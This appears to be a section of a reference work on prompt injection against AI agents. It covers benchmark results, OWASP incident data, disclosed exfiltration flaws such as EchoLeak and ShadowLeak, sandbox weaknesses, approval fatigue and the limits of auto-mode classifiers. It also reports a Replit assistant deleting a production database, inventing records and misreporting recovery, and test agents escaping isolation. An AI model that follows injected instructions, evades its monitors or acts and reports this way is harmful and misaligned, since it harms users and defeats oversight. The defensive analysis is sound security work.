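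Opus 5's browser agent did better still, with no successful attacks in 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of real ones, this result would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3% of scenarios (3 ÷ 129). According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released newer models that month, so these results describe an earlier generation.

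### The trend since 2025

The success rates from Gray Swan's two competitions cannot show a trend, because the second used different models, required attackers to hide their success and counted attempts instead of sessions. Older system-card figures also cannot be compared with Opus 5's attack success rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts, because they come from an earlier Gray Swan benchmark. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on that model in the earlier benchmark succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. According to TechFeed, the newer benchmark, with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, replaced the earlier one because Claude models had nearly reached the best possible score.

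Comparisons on the same test suggest that newer models resist attacks better, but the gains are uneven. The attack success rate within 15 attempts fell by almost two-thirds from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 but barely changed from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol. In Dziemian and colleagues' replay, 45% of the attacks worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. That comparison favours the newer model, because the collection included attacks participants had developed against Gemini 2.5 Pro but none developed against Gemini 3 Pro.

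Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed their email attacks, without adapting them, on models released before and after the challenge. The attacks worked 58% of the time on GPT-4o, 47% on GPT-5 mini, 32% on the hardened model Meta SecAlign and 23% on GPT-5 with high reasoning. On older benchmarks built from fixed templates, the rate was below 5% for SecAlign and at most 0.2% for GPT-5 in agent tasks. Those benchmarks made both models look much safer than they were against emails written by people.

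The newer benchmark may become misleading in a similar way. It too uses a fixed set of attacks, so it does not measure what someone could do after weeks of practice on Opus 5. Gray Swan also gives each participating company the attacks that worked on that company's models. The company can train on them, and its score on similar attacks could then improve faster than its resistance to new ones. To keep up, Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

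### What the tests can and cannot measure

One verified success proves that a model can fail, however unusual the attacker. Competitions can also rank models fairly well. In the indirect injection competition, participants did not know which model they were attacking, most models faced 130 to 160 people, and the Claude models remained the most resistant when the researchers replayed the attacks. But the models ran without the filters that some vendors normally add, because Gray Swan asked for these to be off, and most ran without extended reasoning. Products built on the same models could therefore rank differently.

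The success rates are much weaker evidence about attacks in daily use. Participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which tool call they had to cause, unlike a stranger sending an email. For this reason, Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single message. But the rates are averages over people of very different skill, so an expert could exceed them. Four participants wrote all the attacks in four of the five most reusable families. Participants also had only one message in which to manipulate the agent, whereas OpenAI reports that its automated attacker can steer a browser agent through tens or even hundreds of steps and that it found strategies OpenAI's human testers had missed.

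None of these tests estimates harm. A hidden email reminder and an unauthorised payment each count as one success, although the user might notice the reminder within a day and never recover the payment.

They also leave the agent's permissions fixed. In every LLMail-Inject level, the assistant could send mail to any address, even though the simulated user asked only for summaries and answers. Applying least privilege by removing the send tool would have stopped all 461,640 submissions without affecting those tasks. An allow-list that excluded the attacker's address would also have stopped them. The challenge therefore tests the official guidance's premise that some attacks will get past models and filters, but not its remedy of limiting the impact of those attacks. Gray Swan's latest contest, a three-week bug bounty, may come closer to testing that remedy, because participants attack production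 agent harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools.

### How low a success rate is low enough

Boris Cherny of Anthropic called Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet" (quoted in Willison, 2026). For low-stakes work, such as sorting newsletters when the user can easily reverse a mistake, a well-trained model may need neither a separate filter nor tight restrictions. A builder might gain more from changing models than from adding a filter, since attacks succeeded within 15 attempts ten times as often on GPT-5.6 Sol as on Opus 5.

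On a cautious reading, even a low success rate matters because attackers can make many attempts. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes a 1% success rate for an adaptive attacker as a meaningful risk. If someone sends an injection to 100,000 mailboxes whose assistants each have a 0.2% chance of following it, 200 attacks succeed on average. The total loss is $1,000 if each successful attack costs $5 to put right, but $4 million if each leaks a document worth $20,000. Reducing the success rate from 0.5% to 0.2% cuts the loss by 60% in both cases, but the attacker can make up the difference by sending two and a half times as many emails.

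When Dziemian and colleagues took attacks that had succeeded against a Claude or GPT model and tried them again on the same model, at least half worked. An attacker who finds a successful email by practising on their own account could therefore do far better than the 0.2% average, at least against users whose assistants have similar tools and tasks. Training makes such an email harder to find, but once the attacker has one, the damage depends on what each assistant can access and do.

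## Incidents and disclosed flaws in deployed products

Incident records cover products that people use at work, whereas competitions test systems set up to be attacked. But the records include only the cases that someone noticed and reported.

### OWASP's incident data

For its 2026 list, OWASP compared its practitioners' vote with incident records for the first time. The security company ReversingLabs reports that OWASP collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. OWASP built classifiers to read them and found that 6,639 (86%) had enough detail to sort. Invicti gives the same figures.

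The project leaders gave the vote three-quarters of the ranking's weight because a single unusual year of data could otherwise override the judgement of hundreds of practitioners. If each risk were scored from 0 to 1 on both votes and incidents, a risk with the top vote and no incidents would outscore one with the most incidents and no votes by 0.75 to 0.25.

This weighting raises prompt injection's rank. According to Infosecurity Magazine, it would not have made the top ten on incidents alone. Voters ranked misinformation near the bottom, but it ranked near the top in the incident data. It rose from ninth place to seventh.

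The vote and the data match more closely on excessive agency. Michael Bargury of Zenity, quoted in OWASP's announcement, calls it the risk where the two match most clearly. Invicti repeats this but also describes sensitive information disclosure, ranked second, as the only entry where they match fully. The mismatch may arise partly because excessive agency describes what an application can do and disclosure describes what happened to the information, whereas prompt injection describes how an attacker got in.

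### Why few incidents count as prompt injection

OWASP attributes the low count to a "defense effect", in which security teams work so hard against prompt injection that few successful attacks reach a public database. This is plausible but hard to disprove, since OWASP could cite a high count as evidence of serious risk and a low one as evidence that the defences work. It also implies that prevention works better in practice than OWASP suggests when it advises readers to assume that someone will fool the model. The explanation and the advice could both be right if real attackers have so far been less persistent than those in controlled tests, or if limits on access stopped the harm after the model had failed.

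Under-reporting is a second possibility. The AI Incident Database, a collection of AI harms, relies on submissions from the public and from experts, so MIT, which classifies its reports, warns of sampling bias. Some failures are also easier to notice than others. A lawyer can discover that a cited case does not exist, and a company will notice a missing database, but an assistant that leaks a file may leave no visible sign. Under-reporting would therefore lower the count for prompt injection more than the count for misinformation, though nobody knows by how much.

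Labelling may also matter. If a manipulated assistant leaks a file, the incident is both prompt injection and sensitive information disclosure, but a classifier that assigns one label can record only one of them. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes a flaw of the same name in Microsoft's Copilot and matches its steps to five categories of OWASP's first list: prompt injection, excessive agency, insecure output handling, information disclosure and overreliance. OWASP's separate report on agents links prompt injection to six of its ten categories of agent risk, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026).

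In another catalogue, from the analyst firm AIMultiple, fabricated claims about real people and companies form the largest group. Among its security categories, the hijacking of an agent's goal, usually by prompt injection, ranks first. The catalogue is weak evidence of how common attacks are, but it shows that prompt injection can move from outside the top ten to the top of a list when the compiler sorts incidents differently.

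The last explanation is that practitioners overestimate the risk. Voters work in security and think about attackers, which might also be why they ranked misinformation so low. Mend.io, another security vendor, makes this argument and adds that the most expensive recorded failures had no attacker. Incident counts do not measure cost, so this second claim needs other evidence. Past incidents may understate future risk, because companies have only recently given many agents access to mail, files and payments.

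Labelling is the only one of these explanations that can be checked on an individual case, and EchoLeak supports it. The others may also be right, but the published counts are not enough to tell them apart.

### What counts as an incident

Vulnerability databases list flaws whether or not anyone exploited them, so a flaw can count as an "incident" even if no one was harmed. EchoLeak would count as one, although Microsoft knows of no victim.

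*GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, a public dataset, defines "incident" even more broadly. It includes real attacks, disclosed flaws, demonstrations by researchers and findings by red teams. It also has one entry for each probe in garak, NVIDIA's tool for testing language models, so some entries describe tests that anyone can run rather than events. The dataset's announcement gives a total of 7,725 entries, which is close to OWASP's total. The two collections may overlap, but their similar size does not prove it. Each entry in the dataset is labeled to show whether a person curated it, a person reviewed it or it remains as the software produced it.

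Other records mix attacks on AI systems with attacks that use them. According to the news site Claw Times, OWASP's review of early 2026 covers eight incidents, including one in which attackers used Anthropic's Claude to automate work against Mexican government agencies. Claude was the attackers' tool, so neither an injection filter nor limits on what the agencies' own AI applications could do would have been the relevant defence.

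ReversingLabs writes that OWASP now has evidence to support its advice to contain the damage. The incident data supports the premise that applications fail in ways that cause damage. Showing that containment reduces the damage would also require data on which limits each application had and what happened in similar applications without those limits.

Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, disputes the high rank of excessive agency. He argues that an agent needs freedom to find and repair its own weaknesses, and that nobody can approve its behaviour in advance because it behaves differently on every run. The second point is a good objection to approving whole plans but a weaker one to fixed permissions, because a login restricted to one customer's record cannot open the others, however the agent behaves.

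### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) let an attacker extract a company's internal data by sending an employee one email. Aim Security found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

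The attack resembled the email example from the start of this reference, except that Copilot could not send email on its own. The stranger's message stayed in the employee's mailbox until the employee asked Copilot an ordinary work question. Copilot then retrieved the message together with internal material the employee was allowed to read. The message led the model to put some of that material into a web address in its answer. The employee's software automatically loaded the address as an image, which sent the data to the attacker without the employee clicking anything.

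Microsoft had three safeguards in the way, as Reddy and Gujral describe:

- A filter scanned incoming text for injections. It missed the email, which read like a routine request to a colleague.
- Another program removed outside links from Copilot's answers. It did not recognise the kind of link that the attack used.
- A browser rule allowed images only from approved addresses. One approved address belonged to a Microsoft service that would fetch content from elsewhere, so the attack used it as a relay.

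The filter failed because the text of the email did not look like an attack, which is the reason OpenAI gives for distrusting such filters. The other two safeguards, which did not depend on detecting malicious intent, failed because Microsoft had built them incompletely. The link remover covered too few formats, and the list of approved addresses included a service that could do more than its approved use required.

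Copilot had no send tool, so the attacker had to leak the data through a less direct route that was still open. Copilot's broad read access to the employee's mail and files determined how much the attacker could take.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection used to steal data from a production AI system. Researchers at Aim Security carried out the attack, and Microsoft reported no use of it against customers. Microsoft made some changes in April 2025 and completed the fix on its own servers in May, before the public announcement on 11 June.

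*Trust No AI* (2024) describes a similar flaw in Copilot from February 2024. A phishing email led Copilot to search the user's inbox and hide the results in a link, which the user had to click to send the data. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July 2024, but six months later Copilot was still reading strangers' emails alongside internal files, and Aim Security had found a way to send data out without a click.

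Reddy and Gujral suggest strictly separating outside text from internal documents, which they think could have blocked EchoLeak. But one method they offer is close to Spotlighting, which Nasr and colleagues' adaptive search nearly always defeated. Keeping a stranger's email out of any request that also uses internal files would be a much stronger defense, though it would also prevent Copilot from comparing a customer's complaint with the company's own records, which is the kind of work people buy it for.

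### Flaws in other products

ShadowLeak affected ChatGPT's Deep Research when users connected it to Gmail. An email with hidden text could lead the agent to collect sensitive data from the inbox and visit a web address containing that data. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so the user's browser and their organization's monitoring might have no record of it. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. As with EchoLeak, there is no public evidence of victims.

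Coding agents have a different weakness, because their work requires them to run commands. Cursor, an AI code editor, had a list of commands that its agent could run without asking. Help Net Security reports that an attacker could tamper with the environment in which those commands ran, so that a normally harmless command had a harmful effect. Cursor would still approve the command automatically because it was on the list.

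In Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, the agent's output could change the boundary of its sandbox. The sandbox was meant to restrict the agent even when an attacker controlled the model, but such an attacker could change the boundary. A sandbox can serve as an impact constraint only if its boundary is set by something the model cannot write to.

The table lists these flaws, along with the older Copilot flaw and one in Amazon Q for Business, an assistant for company data.

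| Flaw | Entry point | Filter present | Permission that turned manipulation into harm | Vendor's fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot, 2025 | A stranger's email | Yes, and the attack got past it | Reading mail and internal files; loading images automatically | Change on Microsoft's servers; reported limits on outside links, images and messages |
| ShadowLeak, ChatGPT Deep Research, 2025 | An email with hidden text | – | Reading the inbox; visiting any web address | Fixed in August 2025; method not described |
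| Codex CLI, CVE-2025-59532 | The agent's own output | – | Changing the sandbox's boundary | – |
| Cursor, CVE-2026-22708 | The environment in which commands run | – | Running listed commands without approval | – |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, 2024 | A phishing email | – | Searching the inbox; displaying links | Fixed in July 2024; method not described |
| Amazon Q for Business, by 2024 | – | – | Displaying links that could carry data out | Stopped displaying links |

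In the four assistant flaws, data left through a web address, and none of the attacks needed a tool for sending messages. A developer who reviews only an agent's listed tools would therefore miss this route.

### What the vendors changed

Amazon's fix is the clearest example of removing a capability. Its assistant no longer displays links, which stops attackers from using them to carry data away but also means honest users have no links to click. Microsoft similarly blocked image loading after Rehberger's earlier report.

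Microsoft's response to EchoLeak is harder to classify. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now strips certain links and embedded images from outside content before the model reads it. They list this as input filtering, but the software removes every item of that type without having to decide whether the sender is malicious. They also mention new options that keep Copilot from using outside messages in certain situations, which removes untrusted input as Meta's Rule of Two describes. Microsoft may also have retrained its filter.

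OpenAI's Safe Url now checks the addresses that Deep Research visits, which ShadowLeak used to send data out. OpenAI presents it as a general protection, not as the August 2025 fix.

In most cases where the fix is public, the vendor removed or narrowed a capability. The sample is tiny and may exaggerate this pattern, because users can see that links have disappeared but not that a classifier has improved, and vendors have little reason to tell attackers what a classifier now detects. OpenAI also took the other approach with its Atlas browser, training the agent against the attacks the company had found.

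These repairs have usually been narrow. They blocked the route a researcher had found for sending data out, but left the assistant able to read both strangers' messages and private files. That may be reasonable for a product whose purpose depends on reading both, but other researchers can still look for another route.

### Constraints that failed

EchoLeak used an approved relay, much as the Cowork leak used Anthropic's own servers. In both cases the vendor trusted a destination without considering everything an attacker could do there. Cursor's list had the same problem, because it specified which commands the agent could run but did not control what those commands would do.

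The most serious containment failures of 2026 happened during AI companies' own tests. In July, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (METR, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*), and Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests it had misconfigured (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). No outside attacker had manipulated those agents, but a gap in a sandbox can let an agent out whether or not an attacker is directing it.

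A missing constraint can do as much damage as a faulty one. In 2025 a Replit coding assistant deleted a live production database despite instructions to change nothing. It then invented thousands of records and wrongly reported that the data could not be restored. Again, no attacker was involved. An account without permission to delete the database would have prevented the loss.

Even with these cases, constraints are less fragile than filters. Once Microsoft had found the relay, it could close that gap for every future email, but an attacker who meets an improved filter can try another wording. It is hard to know how many other gaps remain. Researchers found these by attacking the constraint itself instead of trying new phrases on the model.

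### Attacks found in use

Help Net Security describes attacks that reached users. In March 2026, attackers placed a backdoor in LiteLLM, a component that many agent frameworks use to communicate with language models. Users downloaded the altered versions nearly 47,000 times in the three hours they were available. The publisher of the postmark-mcp tool released fifteen clean versions before adding one line of code that sent data out.

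In both attacks, the attackers changed software that the agents' owners had chosen to trust, so neither attack depended on persuading a model. Help Net Security's headline attributes most agent security failures to prompt injection, but OWASP's link between prompt injection and six categories doesn't show how many incidents it caused, and several of the article's main examples work in other ways. A filter that scans emails for instructions would not examine a tool's code. Restricting outgoing connections could limit what an altered tool leaks, if the restriction covers the tool as well as the model's own commands.

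Many injections on the open web still appear to be crude. Those that Chen and colleagues collected from real websites rarely worked on the tested agents until an automated attacker revised them. This result does not show how many people encountered the original injections or lost anything because of them.

The low success rate of the unrevised attacks partly supports OWASP's defence effect, because today's agents appear to resist most of the attacks they encounter by chance. But the low rate is equally consistent with attackers not having tried very hard yet. The security company Citadelo writes that exploitation of prompt injection in production is becoming rarer, but its only evidence is OWASP's incident count, and a single count cannot show a trend.

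### What the public record leaves out

Researchers publish attacks that work and have little to report when they fail to break an assistant, so nearly every published flaw involves at least one defence that failed. If a filter stopped 999 of 1,000 different attacks, a researcher would write about the one that succeeded, and a reader who knew only the published cases would conclude that the filter never works. The same applies to sandboxes and lists of approved addresses.

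Vendors choose what to disclose. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers without any action from customers, so few would have known about it without the announcement in June. Counts of security advisories are also hard to interpret. Help Net Security lists 57 for n8n, a tool for automating workflows, 22 for Claude Code and 15 for AutoGPT, an agent framework. A high number may mean that a product has many flaws, that many researchers examine it or that its maker reports problems openly. A product with no advisories may have had less attention.

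Public incidents are likely to understate the benefit of limiting what an assistant can do, because prevented harm is hard to count. A filter records the messages it blocks, though some of those are false alarms and others would have failed anyway. Withholding a tool often leaves no record, because an attacker may never try to make an assistant send mail if it cannot do so.

These gaps make it impossible to calculate the success rate of either kind of defence from incidents. That would require counting the attacks on systems with each defence, including those that failed, but vulnerability databases list flaws rather than attacks. EchoLeak shows that a filter, a link remover and a list of approved addresses all failed in one product, but not how many earlier emails each had stopped.

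## How approvals, sandboxes and permissions work in daily use

A constraint protects people only if they leave it switched on and can afford to run it. Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on this. Its coding agent, Claude Code, can ask a programmer for permission dozens of times a day. Anthropic sells the product and chose what to publish, but independent researchers have tested some of its claims.

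### How often users approve

Originally, the agent in Claude Code could read files freely but had to ask users before changing a file, running a command or using the network. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's later post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the share at 97%.

A high acceptance rate does not prove that users are careless, because most requests are harmless. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would accept 99.9% of requests, and someone who never reads them would accept 100%. The overall rate is therefore almost useless for judging how many dangerous requests people catch. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests, which is a better clue to whether they are careless. Some of that gap may be due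 to taste, since people can dislike a safe plan.

Many users also set Claude Code to prompt them for approval less often. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allow any Python or Node program, which in practice allows nearly everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks bypassed.

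*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the user had approved a prompt that showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A command that runs a setup script, for example, looks routine whatever the script contains. The collection includes only cases that went wrong, so it cannot show how often automatic approval leads to damage.

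### Tests with planted requests

To test whether people catch dangerous requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with approval fatigue.

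Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same 1,053 commands, including 800 that a tester had approved. The testers blocked only six that the classifier let through, so having both review every command would have stopped 943.

The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had no code of their own to lose, so they had less reason to read carefully than a programmer working on a live system. Anthropic also used the result to justify a change to its product. But even if the testers had rejected three times as many of the dangerous commands, they would still have approved more than half.

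Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found that people reviewed actions more carefully in a shorter test. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who decided on every action refused 60% of the unrequested ones. This figure is not comparable with Anthropic's 13.6% because participants saw only 18 prompts, all in plain language, and some of the unrequested actions were mild.

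A second group approved or rejected only the actions that a model referred to them. The model referred all seven unrequested actions, but participants approved 46% of them. Even a detector that catches every unrequested action therefore gives limited protection if the person making the final decision tends to approve.

A third group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them as prompts. This group blocked only 40% of unrequested actions. Yan added some participants to this group after the initial random assignment, so the comparison between groups is less reliable than the finding that people rarely commit to a firm rule.

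*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115. Their permission decisions depended on the risk and scope of an action, whether it fit the task and where the agent was running. Trust and time pressure affected how closely they looked at requests. The researchers warn against software that treats repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the user may only be tired.

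### Sandboxes and fewer prompts

An agent needs fewer approvals if it cannot reach anything valuable. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in the company's own use of Claude Code.

The operating system enforces the sandbox's limits on files and network access, and both are necessary. Without the network limit, a manipulated agent could send out any secret it read, and without the file limit, it could escape the sandbox by changing files outside the project. The limits also apply to every program the agent's commands start, so the agent cannot avoid them by putting the harmful step in a script.

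If the 84% reduction applied evenly, a session with 60 prompts would drop to about ten. In Anthropic's experiment, testers still approved about five of every six dangerous commands that early in a session. More attentive users would therefore add little protection, so most of the gain must come from the sandbox boundary.

The 84% figure measures interruptions, not attacks prevented, and users can still approve exceptions to the sandbox. When the agent tries to contact a new server, Claude Code asks the user whether to allow it. Anthropic acknowledges that a tired user's approval or a persuasive prompt injection can lead Claude Code to run a command outside the sandbox. The first version of Cowork avoided this because no component could grant an exception.

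Approval can also come too late. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws that let code run before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, a programmer opened a project from someone else, and Claude Code ran a command from the project's settings before asking whether the programmer trusted the folder. Claude Code now waits for the answer before it reads such settings.

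### Auto mode

Auto mode, which Anthropic added in 2026, passes many of these requests to a classifier. It works as follows:

1. Claude Code allows low-risk actions without consulting the classifier. These include reading files, editing files inside the project and anything that a narrow rule of the user's permits.
2. For other actions, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It does not see the agent's explanations or the outside text the agent has read, so an injected web page cannot address it directly.
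3. A quick first pass errs on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, a second pass reasons about the action and makes the final decision.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or twenty in one session, Claude Code asks the user.

A separate filter scans outside text before the agent reads it and adds a warning if the text looks like an injection.

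Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 tool calls by its employees and on 52 real cases in which an agent had tried to do more than the user wanted. The first pass alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of the dangerous ones. Adding the second pass reduced the share of harmless actions blocked to 0.4%, but more than doubled the share of dangerous actions missed, to 17%. The 17% is imprecise because it represents only about nine misses, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. On 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, the classifier missed 5.7%.

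In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but misclassified it as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who tells an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Injection filters have a similar difficulty.

### Outside tests of auto mode

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested auto mode in April on 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but its limits were not. The agents took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode missed 81% of the excessive ones. More than a third of the 253 actions bypassed the classifier because they were edits to files inside the project. Among the 160 actions it did check, the classifier missed 70% of the excessive ones and wrongly blocked 32% of the acceptable ones.

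Ji and colleagues deliberately chose ambiguous tasks and say that their result does not contradict Anthropic's 17% figure. The result shows how strongly a classifier's error rate depends on the task. It also exposes a gap in auto mode's design, because an agent can often edit a file to get the same effect as a command that auto mode would have checked.

Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions and shared the successful ones with Anthropic. Anthropic gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. The miss rate then fell from 12% to 7% on a test set that included the shared attacks and others Anthropic had not seen.

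In a commissioned evaluation, the company Trajectory Labs tried 72 indirect injections, ten times each, on three recent Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. Even without any permission checks, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09%, which would be about two successes in 2,160 attempts. Nearly all of the resistance therefore came from the models, so the test is weak evidence of what auto mode's classifier added.

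The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are more informative about classifiers. Attacks succeeded in 19% of attempts when the model had full access. Auto-review, a comparable feature of OpenAI's Codex, cut that by about two-thirds, to 5.8%. The testers had optimised the attacks against an older Claude model, not against either company's reviewer, so attacks adapted to the reviewer might succeed more often. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

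| Reviewer | Test | Share of dangerous or unwanted actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Paid testers | One dangerous command each; commissioned by Anthropic | 13.6% |
| Auto mode | The same commands | 89% |
| Auto mode | 52 real cases; Anthropic | 83% |
| Auto mode | 1,000 artificial data leaks; Anthropic | 94% |
| Auto mode | Apollo Research's attacks, after improvements | 93% |
| Auto mode | Ambiguous tasks; Ji and colleagues | 19% |
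| People without a software background | Seven unrequested everyday actions; Yan | 60% |

Only the first two rows compare reviewers on the same actions.

### A constraint that works like a filter

Auto mode stands between the agent and its tools, as an impact constraint does, but its decisions depend on how a model classifies each action. An attacker who controls the agent can therefore try the same theft in several forms. If each attempt to leak data had an independent 5.7% chance of getting past the classifier, the chance of at least one success would be 16% over three attempts and 69% over twenty. Auto mode hands control to the user after three consecutive blocks or twenty in total, which limits the number of attempts, but the user may then approve nearly everything.

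Other parts of auto mode are deterministic. If a user's settings forbid a command, Claude Code applies that rule before the request reaches the classifier. Anthropic has also defined "hard denies", which are kinds of action the classifier should never approve, such as sending secrets to an outside service. These work only if the classifier identifies the action correctly, so they are less reliable than a sandbox that blocks the connection.

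Auto mode is probably an improvement for someone who clicks "approve" without reading or who has turned the prompts off. Anthropic concedes that it is arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully, and still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes to production systems. On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. The published test results cover only Claude Code, so they do not show how well auto mode will work for office tasks.

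### What developers report doing

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who used coding agents in August and September 2026. The respondents came through social media, referrals and the research platform Prolific, so the sample does not represent all developers. Just over half of the respondents worked with proprietary or confidential code, and 38% worked on production systems.

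The survey asked about several safeguards:

- 63% required approval or warnings before risky actions.
- 53% restricted what the agent could access.
- 50% required additional human review of high-risk changes.
- 20% logged or audited the agent's actions.

The most common safeguard is therefore the one that depends most on the user's attention. Nearly half of the respondents did not report restricting access, and few kept the records that monitoring requires.

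Many respondents also said they often approved actions without reading them closely. In total, 64% did so for at least one type of action, including 36% for internet access or connected tools and 21% for secrets and other sensitive files. Among developers who carefully reviewed most of the agent's code, 61% still did so for at least one type. Wu and colleagues conclude that checking code and checking actions are separate habits. This matters for prompt injection because an agent can leak a password without leaving any trace in the code.

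Among developers who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. This suggests that warnings alone will not solve the problem of careless approval, though it doesn't show that awareness makes people careless.

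These answers describe individuals' own habits, so they do not show how many organisations give agents their own identities, restrict permissions centrally or rely on filters. The Claude Code settings data record actual behaviour, which makes them more reliable than people's recollections, but they come from the vendor and cover only its own customers.

An agent that borrows an employee's login can reach everything the employee can. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents*, Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, recommends giving every agent its own identity instead. When an agent works for a particular person, each request should also carry that person's identity, and the agent should be able to do only what both it and the person are allowed to do. The logs then show who asked and which agent acted. This is expert opinion, and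 Thakker offers no measurements of how well the approach works.

### Two federal officials disagree

US government agencies face the same choice between supervising agents and restricting them. MeriTalk (2026), a government technology news site, reports a disagreement at a conference in Washington on 21 October 2026. Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser at Customs and Border Protection, argued that "[the] human has always to be in the loop". Rudolf Rojas, who leads security for a Department of Agriculture IT programme, doubted that agencies could keep a person involved at every step, given cutbacks and limited contract support. He preferred to let agents work under restricted privileges and continuous monitoring, then report back.

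In Yan's experiment, participants who decided on all 18 actions spent 142 seconds on them, or about eight seconds each. If 1,000 employees each had an agent that made 100 requests a day, approvals at that speed would take roughly 219 hours a day, the working time of about 27 full-time staff. If the requests resembled those in the experiment, reviewers working at that speed would still approve 40% of unrequested actions. Slower reviewing might catch more of them but would require more staff.

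This supports Rojas if "in the loop" means approving every step. Phogat may have meant something less demanding, such as setting the agent's goals and keeping the power to stop it. He also wanted to keep personal and law-enforcement information from leaving agency networks, but a monitoring alert that arrives after a leak is too late to prevent it. Monitoring also needs staff, and an agency that cannot afford people to answer approval prompts may not have anyone to read alerts.

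The two positions are compatible if an agency restricts most actions in advance and reserves human approval for the few that are both necessary and hard to reverse. Rojas's rule of not giving an agent his own privileges would reduce the number of such actions. People might also pay more attention to a few important decisions than to many small ones, as the high rejection rate for Claude's plans suggests.

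### Costs of constraints

Restrictions remove functions, as the benchmark losses of CaMeL and similar designs showed, and they need maintenance. Thakker's suggested policy for a coding agent permits only approved commands, access to named servers, and software packages from an internal store. Whenever a project needs a new tool or server, someone has to review the request and update the policy. If that takes too long, developers have a reason to add a broad exception. Thakker warns that lists of permitted servers often fail because teams add public package registries to them.

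Isolation can limit the harm from an attack, but it can also make the product less reliable and the attack harder to notice. When Anthropic ran the whole Cowork agent inside a virtual machine, any startup failure made the product unusable, so the company moved the agent's main program outside and kept only code execution inside. The virtual machine also prevented customers' security software from seeing what the agent was doing. Administrators can collect event logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

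### Costs of filters

Filters are easier to add to an existing product, but they interrupt legitimate work unpredictably. A fixed rule blocks the same action every time, so a developer can plan around it, while a classifier may block an ordinary command that it allowed the day before. In auto mode, the agent can try another route after a block, so most false alarms delay the work rather than stop it. The payroll company Gusto reported that the classifier blocked something in about 10% of its sessions. Anthropic cites this as evidence that the classifier is useful, but the figure does not separate dangerous actions from false alarms.

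Each check also takes time and computing power. In August 2026, Anthropic stopped charging customers on several plans for auto mode's checks and took on the expense itself.

The harm from false confidence is harder to estimate. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Claude works nine times as long between interruptions in auto mode as under the previous default. That saves users much time, but a harmful action that the classifier misses may also go unnoticed for longer. Users may not notice when a system protects them less. Yan's participants reported feeling highly in control under all three systems, including the one that let through 60% of the unrequested actions.
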